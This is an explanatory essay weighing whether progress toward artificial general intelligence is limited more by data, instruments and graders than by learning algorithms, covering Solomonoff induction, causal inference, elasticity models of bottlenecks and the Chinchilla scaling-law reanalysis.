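# Is progress toward artificial general intelligence limited by data and measurement tools more than by the ability to find patterns?

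## The question and the terms it turns on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, including learning tasks that are new to it. The term arose as a contrast to narrow systems, which perform well only on the kinds of task they were built or trained for. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that chess programs could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else, and that people who found this unsatisfying wanted a word for a machine that could do everything.

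Researchers disagree about what limits progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some think it depends mainly on better observations of the world, including more data, more precise instruments to gather it and reliable ways to check results. An instrument here is any device or procedure that turns part of the world into data, such as a telescope, a DNA sequencer or a robot's sensors. Others think the existing data would be enough but that AI lacks pattern-finding, which is the ability to discover a relation that holds beyond the observations behind it, as people do from a few examples.

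Both claims are about a bottleneck, the input whose increase would raise progress most while increases in the others bring little. Economists would compare elasticities, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. The disagreement is about degree, since neither side thinks that a system could learn without data or that data would help a system unable to generalise. An argument that shows only that data is necessary therefore does not address the question.

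### How current systems learn

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Sutskever said the attraction of this stage is that nobody has to think hard about which data to use, because ordinary text already contains so much of what people do and think.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model receives a problem, takes perhaps thousands of steps and submits a solution. A grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempt, and training then makes the steps that led to a good score more likely. In the simplest version, the model learns nothing until the attempt is over. A training environment is a task packaged with its grader so that a model can practise on it many times.

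Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes reinforcement learning as a way of manufacturing data. A company uses computation to generate many attempts, uses the grader to pick out the good ones, and trains the model to produce more like them. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, which is why AI companies also buy demonstrations from human experts in each skill they want.

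That skill-by-skill procedure blurs the line between narrow and general. A model that can write a contract and debug a program is broader than a chess engine. But Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that a whole supply chain of firms builds environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel, and that a humanlike learner would not need these environments. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique; the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. When asked what the second student has, he called it the "it" factor, which doesn't explain the difference.

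### The case for data

Alexander Wissner-Gross made an early version of the case that data limits progress more than algorithms do in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* in 2016. He took six celebrated advances, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari games in 2015, and dated the algorithm and the dataset behind each. On average, the algorithm was about eighteen years old when the advance came, while the dataset was less than three years old. For example, Google's near-human object recogniser of 2014 used a type of network proposed twenty-five years earlier and a four-year-old collection of labelled images, ImageNet. He inferred that good published methods often go unused until somebody assembles the right data. However, six hand-picked successes are weak evidence, and computers were getting faster throughout the period, so the older algorithms may have needed better hardware as much as new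 data.

Jack Morris extended the argument to language models in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025). He counts four breakthroughs and ties each to a newly usable source of data: labelled images, the text of the web, human ratings of answers, and programs such as compilers that can check an answer. He suspects the next will come from video or robots. He also cites researchers who spent about a year reworking a model with a different design from the usual one and reached about the same performance on the same data. That result is evidence against expecting much from small design changes. It is weaker evidence against a radically better learner, since a third design could still outperform both.

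In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues most forcefully that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that most valuable tasks give them nothing to practise on. Programmers have left millions of records of their work, but diplomats and company founders have mostly left descriptions and advice. A model that learns from these is like a chess program that learns from chess commentary and never sees a game. Even a learner a thousand times more efficient would not help, he argues, because it would still have no data to learn from. He does not expect simulation to fill the gap either, because some of the missing information, such as what customers will turn out to prefer, does not exist until a product is on sale. Reed admits that part of this is a guess.

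Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. More Wikipedia articles would add quantity, meaning more data of a kind already held. An expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems would raise quality, because they show skills already in the data, performed better. Coverage concerns skills not yet represented at all, and Forethought's example is how to operate the machines in a factory. Reed's complaint is stronger because it is about coverage. A learner that extracts more from each page can make up for a shortage of pages much more easily than for the absence of any page on the subject.

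### The case for pattern-finding

The main evidence on this side is that people learn from far less data than AI models do. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words between birth and adulthood, while leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). He calls the gap close to a millionfold, though his figures imply only that it is at least about fifty thousandfold. He estimates that counting sight and the other senses would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions, leaving a smaller but still wide gap. People have greater sample efficiency than these models, meaning they need less data or experience to reach a given level of skill.

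Sutskever accepts that evolution could explain the human advantage in vision and locomotion, since it had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and he argues that these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people may have a better general method of learning, and that their existence proves a machine could have one too. If he is right, the world already supplies enough evidence for general intelligence, since every educated adult got there on a tiny share of what the models receive.

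Forethought answers part of Reed's argument by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trains it. A trained network generalises badly, so one that has mastered chess cannot play Go, but a learning algorithm can generalise very well. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both games with the same procedure. If researchers (or AI systems doing research) found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person, the data for each job would become cheap to collect. A thousand workers who recorded their screens and surroundings for four months would supply about 300 years of experience. Forethought concedes that skills specific to one role would take longer, and that firms might refuse to hand over their records.

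Reed and Forethought disagree about whether anyone could find the better algorithm without first having the data. Reed doubts that researchers working only inside a data centre could tell a good learning algorithm from a poor one, because they would lack a broad set of real problems to test it on. Forethought has a reasonable but untried plan to develop the algorithm on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as specialist accounting software or an online game, with a few real-world tasks as a further check.

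The two sides are also discussing different periods. What drove progress over the past decade need not be what would help most now. Patel believes both that better data drove most recent progress and that people learn in some fundamentally better way. Both can be true, since companies may have relied on data for lack of a better method.

### Hosu's essay and the replies to it

An older form of the dispute concerns what AGI would be good for. In 2019 the programmer George Hosu posted an essay on the forum LessWrong titled "Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless". The title is partly a joke, because the general intelligences he meant were the 7.7 billion people then alive. He wrote that most of them could be hired for under two dollars an hour. Hardly anyone thinks that what the world most needs is more people, and Hosu asked why artificial minds should be different.

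Hosu's serious argument is about tools. He argues that Bronze Age people failed to make steel because they lacked the tools, not the intelligence. They had no way to reach the temperature, judge the mixture of iron and carbon, mine enough ore or trade over the necessary distances. Bronze tools made better bronze tools, which in time made all of that possible. Hosu thinks science works the same way. Without Max Planck, whose work began quantum theory, somebody else would have reached the same results within some years. In a Neolithic tribe of hunter-gatherers, Planck would have become a clever hunter or a shaman, because quantum mechanics depends on measurements that nobody there could make.

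Hosu's *Against intelligence* (2021) argues the point using examples from modern physics. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, has limited sensors and storage and can run a limited number of experiments in a day. A perfect reasoner in charge of a materials experiment might still have to wait four days for a shipment of niobium and until next month for the money to buy more.

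Readers of the 2019 essay answered that adding artificial minds need not be like adding people. Artificial minds might be faster, cheaper or better at working together, and any one of those would matter even if each mind was no cleverer than a person. One reader observed that a firm can copy software but must recruit and train every new employee. Hosu replied that in practice each new use of machine learning seemed to need its own team of engineers. That reply now looks wrong because, as Patel notes, a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The readers accepted that physical limits, such as the speed of factory robots or DNA synthesis, would eventually constrain progress, but they saw a great deal of room before that point. More intelligence can help even if something else limits progress more.

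A commenter on the 2021 essay made this exchange more precise with Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If a fraction *x* of the time spent on a discovery goes to something other than thinking, then even infinitely fast thought cannot speed up the whole by more than a factor of 1/*x*. (The comment mistakenly gives 1/(1 − *x*).) The limit is a twofold speedup if experiments take half the time, and a hundredfold speedup if they take a hundredth of it. Hosu and his critics are in effect guessing at different values of *x*. The Planck example shows that some discoveries need instruments, but it does not help them choose a value. The physicists of 1900 all had human minds, so the example cannot show what another kind of mind would have done with the instruments of 1850.

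### Two questions and two kinds of measurement

Hosu's point about tools and Wissner-Gross's point about datasets address different questions, though they seem to support the same thesis. Wissner-Gross was asking what limits the building of AGI, while Hosu was mostly asking what would limit an AGI's discoveries once it was built. The two limits could be different. Building AGI might require only a better learning algorithm, but its discoveries might then be delayed by a shortage of niobium. Or AGI might need decades of workplace recordings for training, but then make many discoveries by connecting findings in published papers that no person had connected.

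In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, rejected Hosu's kind of conclusion about discoveries. He found it implausible that a shortage of real-world data would leave greater intelligence with very little to add, and just as implausible that intelligence would overcome every obstacle. He proposed considering the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much a bit more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. He expects this return to vary by field.

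The questions overlap when a system has to learn by acting on the world. Hosu gives the example of cancer. Engineers can train a program to detect tumours, since further examination or time will reveal who had one. A program to cure them is much harder to train, because a patient who dies under one treatment cannot go back and try another. Here slow experiments delay both building the system and using it.

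The same example shows that "measurement tools" can mean either instruments that observe the world or the tests and graders that measure AI systems. A laboratory can have an excellent microscope but no way to score a model's research plan, and a programmer can score code with a compiler without using any scientific instrument. Graders can also be wrong. Reed cites SWE-bench, a test built from real software repairs, where maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Sutskever suspects that companies design training environments with the public tests in mind, so that scores overstate how useful the models are. In parts of science, instruments also serve as graders, because grading a proposed drug, for example, requires running an experiment.

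### Computation as a third candidate

Computing power may be the limit instead. Sutskever said that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but could not demonstrate them on the machines available. He thinks ideas are now in short supply, since major advances have needed few processors. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics processors. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. Patel objected that the transformer convinced people only as they tested it at larger and larger scales.

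Growth in computation also makes it harder to tell how much other inputs contribute to progress. Forecasters commonly divide AI progress into growth in computation and "algorithmic progress", which is a reduction in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of this second category is really better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for this and adds the possibility that a large part of the gain comes from a few changes in method that help more as computation grows. An apparent improvement in method may therefore owe a good deal to cleaner text or more computation, so evidence for either side of the dispute is weak unless it controls for the other inputs.

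## Theory: what observations alone can reveal

Hosu and his critics disagreed about how much a better mind could do with the observations people already have. Mathematicians can partly answer this by describing an ideal pattern-finder that no other beats on average. If this ideal cannot learn something from a set of observations, a real AI system could not learn it from them either, except by luck or by bringing in outside knowledge.

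### The ideal pattern-finder

Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. Suppose the observations arrive as a string of zeros and ones, such as the pixels of a video, and the task is to predict the next digit. His method, Solomonoff induction, has four steps:

1. Take every program that a general-purpose computer could run. Each program is a hypothesis about what produces the observations.
2. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the observations so far.
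3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight.
4. Predict the next digit by a weighted vote, then return to step 2 when the digit arrives.

Suppose the digits so far are 01010101. One short program prints "01" forever. Another prints those eight digits and then only ones. If the second program is ten bits longer, it gets 1/1024 of the first one's weight, so between them the two programs make 0 far more likely than 1 as the next digit. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), trace the method to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits and to Occam's razor, which favours the simpler one.

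The method needs very little data when the truth is simple. Suppose a program of K bits produces the observations. That program is never eliminated, so its weight stays at 2^−K. All the programs together start with a weight of at most 1, and every wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining weight. More than K mistakes would leave less total weight than the true program has on its own, which is impossible. If the law fits into 1,000 bits, the method therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the data never end. Solomonoff proved a similar result for processes that involve chance, which Hutter refined in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. The bound limits how many mistakes the method makes, but not when it makes them. If two laws differ only in rare events, the method may favour the wrong one until such an event occurs.

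The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes Solomonoff induction as the most data-efficient method possible, on average over all computable worlds. Nobody can run it, because step 2 requires knowing what every program will eventually print, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether a running program will ever finish. A time limit on each program would remove that obstacle but leave far too many programs to try, since there are more programs of 300 bits than atoms in the observable universe. Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining a language model roughly approximates the ideal, because a model that predicts text well has in effect compressed it. They call their arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive".

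Another problem is that the weights depend on the programming language, since switching languages can change a program's length by up to some constant. The difference hardly matters after a billion observations but could determine the prediction after a few. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) denies that any set of starting weights is truly universal and doubts that the method provides a foundation for Occam's razor. If he is right, even the ideal pattern-finder relies on assumptions that do not come from the data.

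### Three frames of a falling apple

In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made a famous claim about how far such a reasoner could get. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in code at one bit per second. The code is a series of pictures of about 4.2 million bits each, sent ten years apart. After the first picture, physicists have two leading theories. Either it shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that changes by fixed rules). The second picture fits the five-dimensional theory and counts against the other. After the third, the physicists have to make a major correction to their laws of motion, and the later pictures hardly surprise them.

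Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". Measuring acceleration takes three frames because two positions give only a speed.

The story isn't evidence, since its author chose a world whose physics people could guess. But counting bits does not rule out the claim. Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds about 7.4 million bits, and the equations of general relativity can be written in far fewer.

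A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the number of raw bits is the wrong measure of information. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains very little information, and the 2,001st frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. More importantly, many laws fit the frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything equally, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. The idea that masses attract each other also fits, but it requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so a reasoner that prefers simple explanations would consider it less likely, even though it is true.

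A second apple in the frame would make matters worse, because the two apples would fall side by side with no visible attraction between them. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction would move each by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that, apparently because of an error in dividing by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than this attraction does. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

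titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that relativity would receive a fairly high probability, which is more than he wrote. The weaker reading is nearly empty, however. Solomonoff's method has every computable theory in its pool before the first frame arrives, so having relativity under consideration is no achievement. The useful achievement would be to favour relativity strongly enough to act on it, and three frames cannot justify that. titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and of some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made by software containing no theory of gravity at all. A reasoner that deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

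The spaceship example supports Yudkowsky's argument a little. Einstein's route to general relativity began with the fact that gravity and acceleration feel the same inside a closed room. An excellent reasoner might get the idea from this ambiguity, even though the ambiguity would prevent it from confirming the idea. But Einstein also had a theory of light based on decades of experiments.

### What limited computation hides

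In another reply, *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous computer scientist grants for the sake of argument that the frames contain enough information, but argues that an answer can follow from the data without anyone being able to work it out. If a man has three siblings, and the first is a brother and the second a sister, no intelligence can deduce the sex of the third, because the information is missing. By contrast, a map of a few hundred cities determines the shortest route through them, but trying every route would take longer than the age of the universe.

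The route example is less discouraging than it looks, because mathematicians have found the provably shortest tour through tens of thousands of points using methods that skip nearly all the possible routes. Genewein and colleagues point out more generally that such limits often describe the worst case, and that good approximate solutions often need far less computation. The post's author also admits that discovering gravity is not much like planning a route. The post is more persuasive about prior knowledge. People reason quickly from little data because they reuse concepts they learned earlier or inherited through evolution, and a system without such concepts would first have to build them from a lot of data.

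*Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery* (2026), a workshop paper on programs that search for formulas, more exactly separates the need for computation from the need for data. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their complexity, and finding the best one is computationally hard in many versions of the problem, but that doesn't mean the search needs a lot of data. In the simplest textbook case, a learner chooses among N candidate formulas, one of which is exactly right. The learner needs about 20 × (ln N + 3) examples to be 95% sure of choosing a formula that errs on at most 5% of new cases. That is about 750 examples for a million billion candidates, and a thousand times as many candidates would add only about 140. (The paper's own result depends on how sharply a formula's output changes with its inputs, not on the number of formulas.) On this account, a shortage of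 computation or of good search methods can easily look like a shortage of data. However, the textbook guarantee holds only for new cases of the same kind as the old ones, and a law of nature should also hold for other kinds.

How much structure can a learner with limited computation extract from a given set of data? Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure it. They consider every program that can run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the possible data X. They then pick the program P that minimises

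|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

which is the length of the program in bits plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of the winning program is the "epiplexity" of the data, meaning the structure a learner with that much time can find. The other term covers whatever still looks random to the learner. A record of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity because no program helps to predict it. An endless repetition of 01 has almost none either, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly.

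The extreme case is encryption, where a pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits. A reasoner with unlimited computation would find no more information in the string than in the key. Finzi and colleagues prove that the string looks like almost pure noise, with almost no structure, to any learner with a realistic limit on computation. The pattern is fully present in the data, but neither more data nor any feasible method would reveal it.

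They also trained language models on simple cellular automata, in which each cell in a row switches on or off according to a fixed rule about its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 updates. Under rule 15 the models learned quickly, under rule 30 they made no progress, and under rule 54 they kept improving as training went on. The amount of data was the same each time and the rules are equally short, so neither explains the difference. For rule 30, the models lacked the right hypothesis rather than the data, because a programmer who guessed that one of the 256 such rules produced the data could test them all in a moment.

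A second experiment used records of chess games. Models given the final position before the moves predicted the games less accurately than models given the moves first, but they extracted more structure. The difference disappeared when the models had little computation. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity usually grows with the computing budget, though they describe an exception. This supports the view that pattern-finding limits progress, since existing data may contain much more structure than today's models have extracted. But epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not whether it is useful for a given task. Computation also cannot create facts about the outside world, so no amount of it will reveal the sex of the third sibling.

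### Watching and intervening

Even with unlimited computation, watching a system may not show what would happen if somebody changed it. Let X = 1 mean that a person's blood contains a certain protein, and Y = 1 that the person is ill. Half of all people have the protein. Of those who have it, 80% are ill, and of those who don't, 20% are.

Suppose 40% of people have both a protein and an illness, 40% have neither, and 10% have each one alone. The protein may cause the illness, the illness may cause the body to make the protein, or a virus may cause both. The virus would produce these percentages if, for instance, half of all people carried it and the protein and the illness each matched its presence or absence about 89% of the time. All three explanations fit the percentages equally well, and they differ only in what happens when a doctor gives people the protein.

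| Explanation | Chance of illness in people found to have the protein | Chance of illness in people given the protein |
|---|---|---|
| The protein causes the illness | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The illness causes the protein | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A hidden virus causes both | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Records of another million people would give a more precise estimate of the 0.8 figure but would not help separate the three explanations. Solomonoff's method would not separate them either. It might give one explanation more weight at the start because its program was shorter, but all three fit the data equally well, so their relative weights would never change. But a trial that gave the protein to a few dozen people chosen at random would probably show whether it causes the illness. Telling the other two explanations apart would take a different intervention, such as curing the illness and checking whether the protein disappears.

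Sometimes an assumption can replace the trial. If doctors know that the protein always appears years before the illness, they can rule out the illness as its cause. Statisticians can also infer which variable is the cause from the shape of the data, given assumptions about how causes and mechanisms relate, but those methods fail here because the figures would be the same whichever caused the other. The data may also include the results of other people's experiments. A language model trained on medical journals learns from thousands of interventions without making any, so training on text differs from passively observing the world.

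This limit counts against one version of the data view. More data of the same kind or a more precise blood test would not help with the protein, because neither lets us change something and see the result. Genewein and colleagues note a similar problem for AI systems that share recordings of their experience, since watching another system act is not always enough to learn how to decide.

### What a more precise instrument adds

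Experiments are also limited by measurement error. If two laws predict readings that differ by less than that error, a single reading is not enough to tell them apart.

Taking more readings reduces random error but not systematic error. If each reading has an independent random error of size σ, the average of n readings has an error of σ/√n. Suppose the two predictions differ by 0.1 units and each reading has a random error of 1 unit. Reducing the average's error to half the difference takes 400 readings. If the predictions differ by 0.01 units, it takes 40,000. An instrument ten times as precise would need only a hundredth as many readings. But if an instrument always reads 0.2 units too high, the average will approach a value that is also 0.2 units too high. Detecting this systematic error requires comparing the instrument with a known standard or with an instrument that works differently.

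The webcam example shows how large these numbers can get. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's laws by about one part in a billion, so over a fall of one metre the two theories differ by a nanometre at most. If a pixel covers a millimetre, the webcam is about a million times too coarse. Making up for that by averaging would require a million million readings, which would take about a thousand years at thirty frames a second. Even then, any slight distortion in the lens would spoil the result.

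Noise can also hide a law even when nobody has proposed a rival to it. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2022) examines how well any method could recover the formula behind a set of noisy observations. A complicated formula takes more bits to write down than a trivial one, so it is preferable only if it saves more than those extra bits in describing the data. That saving shrinks as the noise grows. Beyond a certain noise level, the trivial formula gives the shorter description overall, and no method can identify the true formula from the data. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) adds that near this level, several very different formulas describe the data about equally well.

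A good reasoner is still useful in that situation because it can work out where the rival formulas' predictions differ most and what to measure next, though somebody still has to make the measurement. For example, general relativity departs further from Newton's theory near the Sun, so Mercury's orbit could reveal a difference that a falling apple would not.

### Is progress limited by theory?

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, instead argues from the limits of observation that progress toward AGI is "theory-limited rather than data- or scale-limited". He defines AGI as a non-biological system that can create and improve explanations without limit. A system could match people on nearly every task and still fail his definition if all its explanations came from its training data.

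Thomas's main argument is about which hypotheses a system can represent. A pocket calculator contains knowledge of arithmetic but cannot come up with a new kind of calculation, and he thinks language models are similar. Once engineers have chosen a model's architecture, vocabulary and maximum input length, they have fixed the set of probability distributions over text that it can produce. Pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback select one distribution from this set but cannot add to it. If the right explanation is outside the set, no amount of data will lead the model to it.

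This describes training correctly, but a fixed set of hypotheses can still be large. Solomonoff's method never changes its set, which includes every computable law. Thomas would have to show that a language model cannot represent the explanations general intelligence needs, and he does not.

Learning from examples in a prompt does not take a model outside Thomas's set, because the set already includes its responses to every possible prompt. Still, the same fixed network can follow different rules depending on the examples it reads. It can do much more by writing programs. A model that failed to learn rule 30 by training might still write a short program that tries all 256 rules. Tools and stored notes go beyond the set by Thomas's account, since he lists external memory among the changes that enlarge it. He objects that engineers, not the model, make these changes. But an engineer needs to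 attach a notebook and a code interpreter only once, and people also used writing and algebra to extend what they could think about, while their brains stayed much the same.

A weaker version of Thomas's argument is easier to defend. A model may be able to express an explanation but have no efficient way to find it, as rule 30 illustrates. Thomas also points out that a model's parameters typically don't change when it makes errors during use, so it doesn't learn from them permanently. Genewein and colleagues likewise list continual learning as a clear practical weakness of current models.

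Thomas says that language models nevertheless seem to produce new knowledge because people supply the ideas in their questions, criticise the answers and publish the conversations that went well. That is a fair warning about impressive transcripts, but it fits less well with one of Genewein and colleagues' examples of what AI can now do, in which OpenAI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Selection still matters, but a proof checker can do much of it. Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because checking a proof requires no new observation of the world.

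The causal result supports Thomas less than he suggests. He uses it to show that observation cannot replace theory, and he is right that somebody must first suppose that the protein might cause the illness and decide what would count as changing it. But once all three explanations have been proposed, researchers can use a trial to tell which is right. They cannot do so by more theorising unless they add an assumption that somebody has checked in another way. The result therefore counts against learning from passive observation alone, and it supports the demand for more experiments at least as well as the demand for better theories. Thomas can count it against the data view only because he takes "data" to mean passive observations, but the results of a trial are data too.

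## Models of a bottleneck: what it means for one input to be the limit

The protein example is an extreme case, since no amount of thought about the same records could replace a trial. Usually a researcher can, up to a point, make up for missing data with cleverer analysis, or for crude analysis with more data. Economists have formulas for inputs that partly replace each other, and we can use them to work out under what conditions data or pattern-finding would be the limit.

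### Elasticity and complementarity

An elasticity, such as the percentage rise in discoveries from one percent more data, can change as the inputs grow. How it changes depends on whether the inputs are complements, like left and right shoes, or substitutes, like two brands of shoe. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is zero, more of one input adds nothing without more of the other.

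Suppose output Y depends equally on pattern-finding P and data D:

Y = (½P^r + ½D^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Let both inputs start at 1, so that output is also 1, and then increase pattern-finding tenfold on the same data. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and

Y = 1/(½/P + ½/D) = 1/(0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8.

Infinite pattern-finding would remove only the 0.05 term, leaving an output of 1/0.5 = 2. If σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(P × D), so the tenfold increase in pattern-finding gives an output of about 3.2, and further increases can raise output without limit.

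| σ | Output with 10 times the pattern-finding | With 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

The numbers for σ = 0.5 match those from Amdahl's law when experiments take up half the total time. The dispute over AGI is partly about which value of σ is right. Reed's claim that a learner a thousand times more efficient would still have nothing to learn from implies a σ close to zero. Forethought's case, in which four months of workers' recordings would be enough for a good enough learner, implies a higher value.

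One input can also become the bottleneck because the other improved. With σ at 0.5 and both inputs at 1, one percent more of either raises output by half a percent, so neither is the limit. After the tenfold increase in pattern-finding, doubling the data would raise output by 83%, while doubling pattern-finding again would raise it by only 5%. Someone can therefore think better learning methods would help most today and, without contradiction, expect data to be the limit later.

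All three rows have an elasticity of 0.5 at the starting point, so measuring how AI progress responds to slightly more data today would not show which row is right.

### An estimate from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for two related inputs, the work of AI researchers and the computation they use for experiments. This computation is a little like a scientific instrument, because researchers use experiments to find out whether an idea works.

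Whitfill and Wu asked whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, in which AI systems improve AI software at a rapidly accelerating pace without much growth in hardware. If σ is below 1, even unlimited artificial researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, quickly enough that a fixed human staff could have set it off. They find that implausible.

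Their method relies on prices. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought more of it per employee. If a one percent fall in the relative price of computation raises computation per employee by more than one percent, the two inputs are substitutes. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58.

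They then counted experiments instead of raw computation. As the leading models grow, a realistic experiment needs more computation, so the same hardware can run fewer of them. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ, which can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the equal weights used above, ten times as many researchers would produce about 4.6 times the research if σ is 2.58, and no extra research if σ is zero.

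The data are not enough to choose between these. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much for research as for training each year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the earlier findings "inconclusive". It also cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, a ratio of nine to one rather than the assumed one to three.

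### The scaling law for language models

Researchers have much better measurements of how a language model's error depends on its size and its training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, the largest with over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They summarised the results in a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error:

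L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the results.

- E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having a network of limited size.
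- B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training on a limited sample of text.

DeepMind tested these conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests because Gopher's designers had put too much of their computation into size and too little into data.

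With the published constants, Chinchilla's size term is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.08, and its data term is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.16. By these figures, limited data added about twice as much to Chinchilla's loss as limited size did.

A reanalysis of the same experiments overturned that conclusion. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original charts, then refitted the formula. Their constants give a size term of 0.081 and a data term of 0.075.

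| | 2022 constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Loss removed by doubling size | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Loss removed by doubling data | 0.029 | 0.017 |

Part of the difference arose because the published paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. Restoring the missing digits in all the constants reduces the data term to about 0.14. The rest came from the fitting program, which stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The refit assigns more of the loss to the unpredictability of text and less to a shortage of data.

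Besiroglu and colleagues worked from a partial reconstruction and left out five unusual results. Their constants are still more believable than the originals because they imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, which agrees with the two other methods in the 2022 paper, while the original constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the original advice on balancing model size and data holds up well.

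### What the data term leaves out

The near-equality in the refit results mostly from good planning. Training computation is roughly proportional to size times tokens, so a company with a fixed budget gets the lowest loss when the same small percentage increase in either would reduce the loss equally. DeepMind chose Chinchilla's size and data to be near that point. A company that ran out of text would move away from it, and no increase in size could then bring the loss below E + B/D^b.

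Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that a model sees each token about once, so more tokens also mean more training steps, and the data term includes the effect of both. Researchers can separate the two effects by training on the same text repeatedly. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a 2023 modification of the law in which each repetition adds less than the one before, and their total value is limited. More training steps can therefore replace new text only up to a point.

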